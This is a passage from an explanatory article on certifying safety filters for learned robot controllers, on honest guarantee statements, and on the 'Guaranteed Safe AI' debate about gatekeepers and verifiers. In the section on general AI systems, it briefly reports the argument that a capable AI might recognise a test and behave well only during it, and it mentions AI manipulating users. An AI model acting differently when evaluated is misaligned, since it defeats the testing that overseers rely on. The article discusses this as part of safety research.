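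Collecting the data again with much larger random variations raised median coverage to 88–96% on the quadrotor tasks. Recomputing the margins for the old model also restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large. Margins of that size took up so much of what the motors could do in one step that the altitude constraints would often have needed slack. On the two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, median coverage reached only 64% and 53% even with better data.

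Low coverage is less dangerous when the policy stays far from its limits, because an error larger than the margin matters only if the action barely satisfies the constraint. Actions barely satisfied the constraint on at most 3% of quadrotor steps, compared with 69% of steps for Walker and 99% for HalfCheetah.

In normal conditions, the version of the method based on the learning algorithm SAC violated no encoded constraint in 250 test episodes on each of the six cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. But in the task where a quadrotor follows a three-dimensional path, the filter encoded only the minimum altitude, not the limits on speed, angle and rotation. The quadrotor violated at least one constraint on 12.6% of steps, about as often as with an unfiltered policy. Training with a Lagrange multiplier on all the constraints reduced this to zero and lowered the reward from 213 to 204.

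Two navigation tasks had a barrier for every constraint. In Point Circle 2, where a robot circles inside a square, the filter used slack on 0.3% of steps and no episode was unsafe. In Point Run 0, the robot runs along a corridor and must turn before pushing to avoid a wall. The filter can't plan that sequence because it looks only one step ahead. It used slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26.4% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16.4% for a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter. A larger margin didn't help because it only added slack.

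### Certifying the finished system

Kushwaha and Biron test each candidate margin on the system that uses it, because a margin changes the errors it has to cover. They freeze the policy and set the candidates in advance at 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the original margin. Starting with the largest, they run 300 new episodes per candidate, and a candidate passes if at most 8 of its episodes are unsafe. The procedure stops at the first candidate that fails and returns the last one that passed.

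The procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a margin with a true risk above 5%, even though it may run six tests. It can return a bad margin only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced this use of fixed-sequence testing for prediction algorithms, with one shared set of calibration data. Kushwaha and Biron collect new episodes for each candidate, so no result depends on data from a different controller.

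This certificate doesn't require accurate predictions or zero slack. The test runs the whole system, so a step where the constraints conflict or the solver fails matters only if it changes the outcome of the episode. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) takes the same approach to a system that switches between policies, and counts how many complete runs enter the failure set.

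Sixty-eight of the 80 filtered policies passed at some margin. The table shows four groups of five policies each, with the share of unsafe episodes in 200 further tests. PPO is a second learning algorithm.

| Task and algorithm | Policies that passed | Unsafe at original margin | Unsafe at certified margin | Reward, original → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D quadrotor tracking, SAC | 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 214 → 214 |
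| 2D quadrotor tracking, PPO | 0 of 5 | 7.2% | – | – |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 5 of 5 | 28.0% | 0.1% | 2,710 → 1,878 |
| Walker, SAC | 5 of 5 | 79.7% | 0.1% | 2,546 → 318 |

The policies in the first row passed with no margin because "unsafe" meant violating an encoded constraint, so the 12.6% of steps that broke other limits didn't count. Walker became safe mostly by moving slowly. At its original margin, it violated the speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but those steps were spread over about 80% of episodes.

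None of the 68 policies was unsafe in more than 5% of episodes in the further tests. The worst was unsafe in 8 of 200 episodes, or 4%. That result is consistent with its certificate but would not have qualified it for one, since the threshold for 200 episodes is 4 unsafe episodes.

The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed with a filter added afterwards. For the running robots trained without a safety cost, the added filter cut the average reward from 7,267 to 543.

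### Claims that the authors withdrew

The paper replaces two earlier versions, which Kushwaha and Biron audited before repeating every experiment. An appendix lists the claims that did not survive:

- The earlier versions reported zero violations on the cart-pole tasks. The corrected evaluation found violations on about 14% of steps with the PPO version of the earlier method.
- They reported a 96.8% reduction in violations for quadrotor tracking. The benchmark software had silently replaced the starting states, putting some outside the angle limit, and the path to follow broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps.
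- They claimed formal safety at every step at no cost in performance. The guarantee holds only with zero slack and errors within the margin, and a certified margin costs the running robots much of their reward.
- They claimed that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works. With the margin fixed, coverage ranged from 0.3% to 95% depending on the policy.
- Their conformal theorems assumed exchangeable data, which the change of policy rules out, and needed margins that were infinite at the available sample sizes.

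A binomial bound applies only to the conditions tested, so any mistake in the test set-up affects what it covers. If three hundred episodes begin from the wrong starting states, the bound is exact for those states but doesn't apply to the ones the test was meant to cover.

### Certification during operation

The binomial test needs a number of episodes fixed in advance. An engineer who runs it after every episode and stops at the first pass has many chances to pass by luck, so the 5% error limit no longer holds. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, October 2026) avoids this problem with a test that remains valid however often the engineer checks the result.

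Their controller starts with a large margin and tries to show, while it runs, that a smaller one is enough. At each step it records whether h fell further below its prediction than a candidate margin allows. The hypothesis to reject is that such a miss always has a probability of at least α. The evidence against it starts at 1 and changes after every step:

evidence ← evidence × (1 + λ(α − Z)), where Z is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise

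With α = 10% and λ = 0.5, each step without a miss multiplies the evidence, called an e-value, by 1.05, and each miss multiplies it by 0.55. If the candidate's true miss rate is at least 10%, the expected multiplier is at most 1. The e-value starts at 1, so in that case it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The controller therefore certifies the candidate at 95% confidence when the e-value reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if there are no misses, and each miss cancels the evidence from about 12 steps without a miss.

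The certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point during the test. To use the margin now, the controller needs a limit on how much the risk may have risen since then, calculated from changes in the state, the action and the disturbances. It uses the smallest certified margin for which this limit does not exceed a reserved buffer.

When no margin qualifies, the controller returns to the large one. The method assumes that this margin leaves a permitted action at every state and that the prediction error never exceeds it. The large margin is a certified fallback, in the sense used above, only if someone has established both assumptions separately. A smaller margin makes the constraint easier to meet, so the first assumption also ensures that the filter stays feasible with every other candidate.

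Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze, with 200 runs per setting and an allowed risk of a miss of 30% per step. In one setting, the most permissive of their four variants used 52% of the large margin on average and shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk with its margin stayed within the allowed 30% in all 200 runs, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the share of runs that would exceed it. With adaptive conformal inference, which targets a long-run average, the risk exceeded 30% at some point in 99.5% of runs.

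A risk of 30% per step makes the guarantee for a whole run very weak. The paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set adds up the risk over the steps. In this setting it reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, so it gives no assurance for most of the trip. The robots did much better than the bound, and every run with certified margins reached the goal without touching an obstacle. When the disturbances could change ten times faster, one of the more cautious variants used the large margin almost all the time.

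### What the certificates leave out

A binomial certificate covers one frozen controller. Retraining, a software update or a margin that adapts during operation produces a different controller, which must be tested on new episodes. The e-value method allows the margin to change, but only if the risk rises no faster than the method assumes.

In Kushwaha and Biron's simulations, the SAC policies violated no encoded constraint with the normal quadrotor, but they broke the altitude limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks when the quadrotor was 5% heavier. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the added weight used up half of the extra thrust available. Replacing the learned model with the exact equations of the normal quadrotor made no difference.

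They then certified policies on a mixture in which every episode drew one of six conditions at random, including the heavier quadrotor. Of 20 quadrotor policies, 19 passed. Between 0% and 16% of the heavier episodes were still unsafe. Since only a sixth of the episodes had the extra weight, even a 16% failure rate in them adds less than 3 percentage points to the average. A drone that always carries a load would face the higher rate on every flight.

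**Rare events.** Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without one. Cruise's highest estimate for its software fault was one dangerous collision in 10 million miles. Ruling out even that rate would have required the fleet to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision, six times what it had driven. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, adds that whether any events are recorded also depends on how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked.

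On the cart-pole tasks, the constraints could not all be met at the largest margin, so all 20 policies failed the first test and the procedure never reached the smaller margins. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second sequence that started at a smaller margin, ran new episodes, and certified all 20 policies. They report that the two attempts together have an error probability of up to 10% instead of 5%. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which uses the same kind of test to limit the memory of language models, also ties its guarantee to a sequence fixed in advance.

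Undisclosed retries quickly weaken the guarantee. A controller with a true risk of 5% passes the 300-episode test 3.4% of the time. If a team runs the test 20 times on such controllers, with new episodes each time, the chance of at least one pass is 50%. The published certificate would look the same as one from a single attempt.

### Tests compared with proofs

A proof covers every state in its domain, however rarely the system visits it, and a filter's proof also covers policies that nobody has trained yet. Suppose one in a thousand of the cart's trips begins like Run 3. There is a 74% chance that 300 test episodes include no such start, and the resulting 1% limit on the failure rate would still be correct. A proof for the set p ≥ v²/2 excludes that start, so an engineer knows before the first trip that the brakes cannot handle it.

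The proof assumes a model and a feasible action at every moment, and for many learned systems nobody has established either. For Walker, the per-step theorem was valid, but its conditions often did not hold. The test gave a usable limit and showed how much that limit reduced speed.

Such a test still depends on a model if it is run in a simulator, as all of Kushwaha and Biron's episodes were. Their certificate makes no assumption about the model inside the filter, but applying it to a real quadrotor assumes that the simulator is accurate enough. Real flights would remove that assumption, but a test that may include eight unsafe flights in 300 is hard to justify with people nearby.

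A proof for the normal mass would not apply to the heavier quadrotor, and neither does the test result. But the mass appears in the proof's equations, so an engineer can see that it matters, enter a range of masses and check whether the motors are strong enough for all of them. A test result depends on every condition that stayed the same during testing, including any that nobody recorded.

Testing is therefore the better evidence when failures are frequent and the system is hard to model. If failures are rare and severe, testing would take too many samples to be feasible, and a proof whose assumptions have been measured is more realistic. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) makes such measurements statistically. It uses labelled data to estimate how often a perception system misreads each situation, and puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around each estimate. The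 shield allows for every error rate within these intervals, so its guarantee holds with a stated probability over the data. The guarantee applies only to the conditions in which the data was collected, so intervals measured in daylight don't cover the same camera at night.

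## What an honest guarantee statement contains

A safety guarantee can be true of a model but false of the machine that the model describes. Li and colleagues therefore define two kinds of guarantee, connected by assumptions. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and of the material behind it, such as training data and calibration logs. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in a real environment, and observing that system could prove it false.

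For the cart, "full braking from any state with p ≥ v²/2 prevents a collision" is an abstract guarantee about a pair of equations, while "this cart will not hit the wall of this warehouse" is an operational guarantee. The first implies the second only if, among other things, the brakes can decelerate the cart at 1 m/s² on this warehouse's floor, which an engineer can measure.

Li and colleagues count a condition as an assumption only if it could turn out true or false. "The data seen in operation follow the same distribution as the calibration data" qualifies because a statistical test can refute it. The heavier quadrotor in Kushwaha and Biron's study broke an assumption of this kind. "The environment behaves reasonably" doesn't qualify, because no observation could contradict it.

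### What published guarantees leave unstated

The 104 papers in Li and colleagues' survey consist of 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which monitors and corrects systems while they run. The researchers looked for cues such as "assume", "given" and "provided that". For each assumption they recorded the guarantee it supports and what the paper expected to happen if it failed, and then tried to write it as a formula. They sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds, and one assumption could belong to several, so the 423 assumptions received 637 labels:

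| What the assumption is about | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model represents the system | 35.5% |
| How well the model fits the real system | 14.3% |
| Tools and prior knowledge, such as simulators and cost maps | 10.0% |
| The environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| Starting and operating states | 6.0% |
| Each of nine other kinds, including actuation, sensing, perception and neural networks | under 6% |

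Safety and robustness guarantees often relied on assumptions about the starting state, so many of them hold only when the system starts in a declared region. Two methods that both claim robustness may therefore cover regions that don't overlap. Papers usually treated neural networks as ordinary mathematical functions and gave no specifics about them, so when such a guarantee fails, readers can't tell whether the network was responsible.

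The low share for actuation doesn't prove that researchers ignore actuator limits, because a paper may build the limit into its model, and the labels for models are broad. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about sensing, perception and neural networks may have been counted under these labels. They add that authors may have left assumptions out to save space, so the gaps may not exist in deployed systems.

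They make four recommendations for reporting:

- State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, describe the shape and size of the starting set and how the result changes with its size.
- State what the guarantee requires of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate, and show what happens when these requirements are relaxed.
- Give figures for neural components, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.
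- Separate the uncertainty in data collection from the uncertainty in each run.

They write the last recommendation as a formula:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs (the guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

In the 300-episode test described earlier, α was the maximum allowed rate of unsafe episodes (5%), and δ was the maximum allowed chance of passing a controller that exceeds that rate (also 5%).

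None of the four recommendations covers what a controller does when no permitted action meets its constraints. A guarantee statement about a system that can relax its constraints needs more fields to cover this case.

### The fields of the statement

A guarantee statement should begin with the guaranteed property and the time span it covers. "Safe" could mean that a robot touches nothing, keeps a required distance or stays within an average cost, so the property must be one an observer could measure. Kim recommends specifying whether the claim covers continuous time or only the instants at which the software acts. The theorem in the traffic study by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee covered only those instants.

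The next field lists the states and environment the guarantee covers, so that buyers can compare them with their own use. A cart guarantee that covers only states with p ≥ v²/2 excludes Run 3, and a buyer whose warehouse carts often start in states like Run 3's needs to know that.

Each assumption needs a note on how someone checked it, or the words "not checked". For learned components, the statement also needs to list the knowledge that went into them. Schoellig and colleagues list this knowledge beside the guarantee each learning method can support. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, can support a probabilistic constraint guarantee. But an engineer must first choose a noise model and a kernel, which encodes how smoothly the unknown function varies. If the engineer instead fits a fixed set of functions and chooses the wrong set, the model's uncertainty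 estimates can be too small.

The feasibility field should record whether someone has proved, tested or merely assumed that a permitted action always exists. For an unverified candidate barrier, the entry is "assumed". Readers need this field because the theorem for a hard filter does not apply in states where the filter has no solution.

The statement also has to describe what the system does in those states. The system might use slack, switch to a fallback, repeat its last command or shut down, and the choice can change the outcome. In Run 2, for example, the cart crosses the wall line when it uses slack but stops before the line when it brakes fully.

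A separate field covers what remains guaranteed after that response. A certified fallback may preserve the original guarantee, and a known limit on the slack may limit how far the constraints can be violated. In many systems the correct entry is "nothing", which readers are unlikely to guess from a description of the fallback.

The statement should give the number of steps and episodes with relaxed constraints and the size of the largest relaxation. Frequency alone can mislead. In the Ant task, the method with fewer overshoots had larger ones.

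A guarantee statement should count fallbacks separately and break the count down by cause. A faster solver may fix repeated timeouts, but an infeasible constraint calls for a design change.

Any statistical bound should come with the number of episodes and failures, the definition of failure, how testers chose the starting states, and how many times they ran the test. Without the last figure, a reader can't tell a genuine 95% confidence level from the best of 20 attempts.

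Finally, the statement should list the changes that void the claim, such as retraining, a new load or a different floor. To do this, it must name the exact software and hardware covered. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

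### A claim rewritten

**The company, the filter and all the test figures in this example are invented.**

A company sells a safety filter for warehouse carts with the sentence "Our filter guarantees safety, with 99% constraint satisfaction." The cart follows the same equations as the one in earlier sections, and a learned policy decides when it coasts and when it brakes. The filter uses the second-order barrier condition with both gains at 1, and slack with an exact penalty. The company ran 600 tests with a real cart and a padded wall, drawing the starting states at random from one warehouse's records. An accurate statement would look like this:

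| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Property and time span | The cart does not touch the wall. The proof covers all future time under continuous control. The tests covered runs of up to 10 seconds with control every 0.1 seconds. |
| States and environment | The proof covers starts at up to 2.5 m/s with p ≥ 2v. The tests covered starts from one warehouse's records, on a dry, level floor with a fixed wall. |
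| Assumptions and checks | Brakes deliver at least 1 m/s²: the weakest of 200 test stops reached 1.04. Sensor readings are exact: false, with errors of up to 1 cm and 0.02 m/s, which the proof does not allow for. |
| Feasibility | Proved in the model for the starts covered by the proof. Known to fail for some other starts. |
| Response when infeasible | The filter brakes fully and records the shortfall as slack. |
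| Still guaranteed then | Nothing. |
| Relaxations | 593 of 59,300 steps, in 50 of 600 runs. Largest shortfall: 3.8 m/s². |
| Fallbacks | Three solver time-outs, each followed by one step of full braking. |
| Statistical bound | Contact in 9 of 600 runs, at up to 2.4 m/s. With 95% confidence, contact occurs in at most 2.6% of such runs. The company planned one test in advance and ran it once. |
| Void if | The software changes, the load exceeds 200 kg, the floor is wet or sloping, or anything in the cart's path moves. |

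"Guarantees" had to be removed as a description of the whole product, because the proof covers only a model and a limited set of starting states. "Safety" was narrowed to "does not touch the wall", since nobody tested whether the cart hits people or drops its load. "99% constraint satisfaction" was correct as a share of control steps, but a buyer could easily have read it as the share of trips without a collision, which was 98.5%. The filter also relaxed its constraint in one run out of twelve.

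The new statement is also more useful to the company's engineers. Suppose that 520 of the 600 runs started in the set covered by the proof, and that none of these used slack or ended in contact. This supports an upper limit of 0.6% on contact from such starts, even though the real sensors are less accurate than the proof assumes. Suppose also that full braking would have stopped the cart in time in four of the nine contacts, but not in the other five. The first four are a reason to add a certified fallback that brakes fully while there is still room to stop, and the other five are a reason to fit stronger brakes or lower the speed limit.

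### Requirements in aviation, autonomous products and EU law

The closest existing match is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the standards organization ASTM. It covers drones with functions not certified by traditional methods, such as a learned autopilot. Like the Simplex architecture, it pairs such a function with a safety monitor, a switch and a trusted recovery function.

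The designer must set bounds within which the aircraft counts as safe. If the aircraft leaves them, the safety system has failed, even if the recovery function was doing its best at the time. The designer must also compute the system's coverage:

coverage = states where some recovery function is assured to work ∩ states where some monitor is assured to detect the problem

The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both sets. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. For the cart, with full braking as the recovery function and a perfect monitor, the coverage is p ≥ v²/2. Run 3 starts outside it, so an operator following this rule could not start the cart there.

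The ASTM standard makes coverage and response times mandatory but some of the reporting optional. It only recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. The recovery function must have an output ready when the monitor selects it, but the standard only recommends a warning to the monitor when no output is ready. It does not require publishing how often recovery took place.

UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, is broader. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still lists the third edition, from March 2023, as the latest. For a fleet of trucks, UL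 Standards & Engagement expects a safety case to cover thousands of questions, such as what happens when mud covers a sensor. The answers describe how the fallback responds, what timing the developer assumed and what test or field evidence supports the response. A safety case can therefore include all the fields above, but it is far too long to be the statement a buyer reads.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. After a postponement, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

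The article doesn't prescribe a metric, although it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider could declare 99% for the invented filter, with the metric named as "share of control steps". That would be accurate, but most buyers would misunderstand it. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to present this information clearly and without misleading statements. Such text guides interpretation but creates no separate duty. If a benchmark or a regulator's guidance set a stricter meaning for "relevant" metrics, providers could have to report figures per trip and a count of relaxations.

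### Quantitative guarantees for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more general than a cart. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This gives an abstract guarantee in Li and colleagues' sense.

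Guarantees vary in strength. A guarantee may be a proof for every input, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power. The estimate may still be wrong at whatever point the computation stops, so a statement has to specify which of the three applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for highly capable systems. Testers may miss failures that an adversary later finds, and a system that recognizes a test could behave well only during it. Conditions can also change after testing. In their example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, and human drivers then become more aggressive around such cars. They infer from the clean record that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a reasonable rough estimate, but the upper limit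 at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds disputes the approach. One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Another is that after proving safety within a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather identify specific threats directly. The talk's most extreme example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows.

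A safety filter's proof doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the objection about parameters is weaker than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can work the same way, with a "gatekeeper" that lets through only outputs that pass verification.

The objection about world models is harder to answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. While the system runs, a monitor can compare predictions with observations and switch to a cautious fallback when they disagree. The cart's proof already uses a bound instead of an exact value. It assumes braking of at least 1 m/s², so it also covers brakes that deliver 1.04.

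This reply works where engineers know which quantities matter and can measure limits on them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct such a cautious model of human psychology, for instance to prove that an AI will not manipulate its users. Nobody has an established way to do this, so no one could check the most important assumption in a chatbot's guarantee.

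The two sides also disagree about what the proposal promises. When a critic took the aim to be a failure rate of 0%, Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself include a probability of harm. A proven limit of 1% would be valuable for many systems, and critics who dismiss the proposal because certainty is impossible are attacking a stronger claim than its supporters make. But a 1% limit proven using a model applies to that model, and the real rate of harm could be higher if the model is wrong.

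*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fully general system that can modify itself without limit. The argument extends results such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behavior for every possible program. But a verifier can avoid having to decide every case by rejecting whatever it fails to prove safe, as a shield does, although it will then reject some safe actions. The result therefore limits how general a certified system can be, but still allows guarantees about restricted outputs such as braking commands.

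Such guarantees remain rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that formal verification has so far had little use in production systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and describes them as still hard to build.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that AI was improving faster than expected and that developing specialized systems for this work had become less valuable. By May 2026, Ammann, the new director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now focuses on verification tools that AI agents can use, starting with cybersecurity.

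Software is a good place to start, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a person's. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. For a safety filter, these are the guarantee statement's fields for the property, the states covered and the assumptions.

### Objections to fuller statements

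No list of assumptions can be complete, so the statement should describe its list as the known assumptions and never as all of them. An engineer can list the assumptions used in a proof, but the conditions that everyone took for granted are harder to identify. The cart's proof, for example, also assumes that the floor doesn't collapse and that nobody has tied a rope to the cart. Monitoring can catch some failures of these unlisted assumptions. If the cart slows down less than the model predicts, the software can respond before it determines whether the cause is oil, a slope or a worn brake. Monitoring reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the Cruise accident, a mismatch in wheel rotation did stop the car, but only after it had dragged the pedestrian.

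Long statements may also go unread. Ten rows are too many for a passenger or a busy warehouse manager, who needs a summary that can stand alone. For the invented filter it could be:

"In 600 test runs in conditions like yours, the cart hit the wall 9 times. Do not use it on wet or sloping floors or near people."

The full table is for the engineer, insurer or regulator who has to decide whether those conditions match. A summary can leave out the slack and the solver, but it has to include the failures and the main limits on use, because they could change the manager's decision.

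Commercially, the most serious objection is that candour penalizes careful developers. A company that reports nine collisions and 50 runs with relaxed constraints will look worse than a competitor that advertises "99% satisfaction", even if the competitor's cart is more dangerous. Better wording can't solve this, because the careful company loses sales whenever buyers compare it with a competitor that doesn't report its failures.

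Until buyers or regulators demand comparable figures, a careful company bears most of the disadvantage of being candid. A common format would help, because competitors would have to fill in the same fields or visibly leave them blank. Large buyers, journals and standards bodies could each require one without waiting for legislation. Companies could still improve their figures by testing from easy starting states. Li and colleagues suggest benchmarks that vary the starting states, and having an independent tester choose those states would make it harder for companies to select easy ones.
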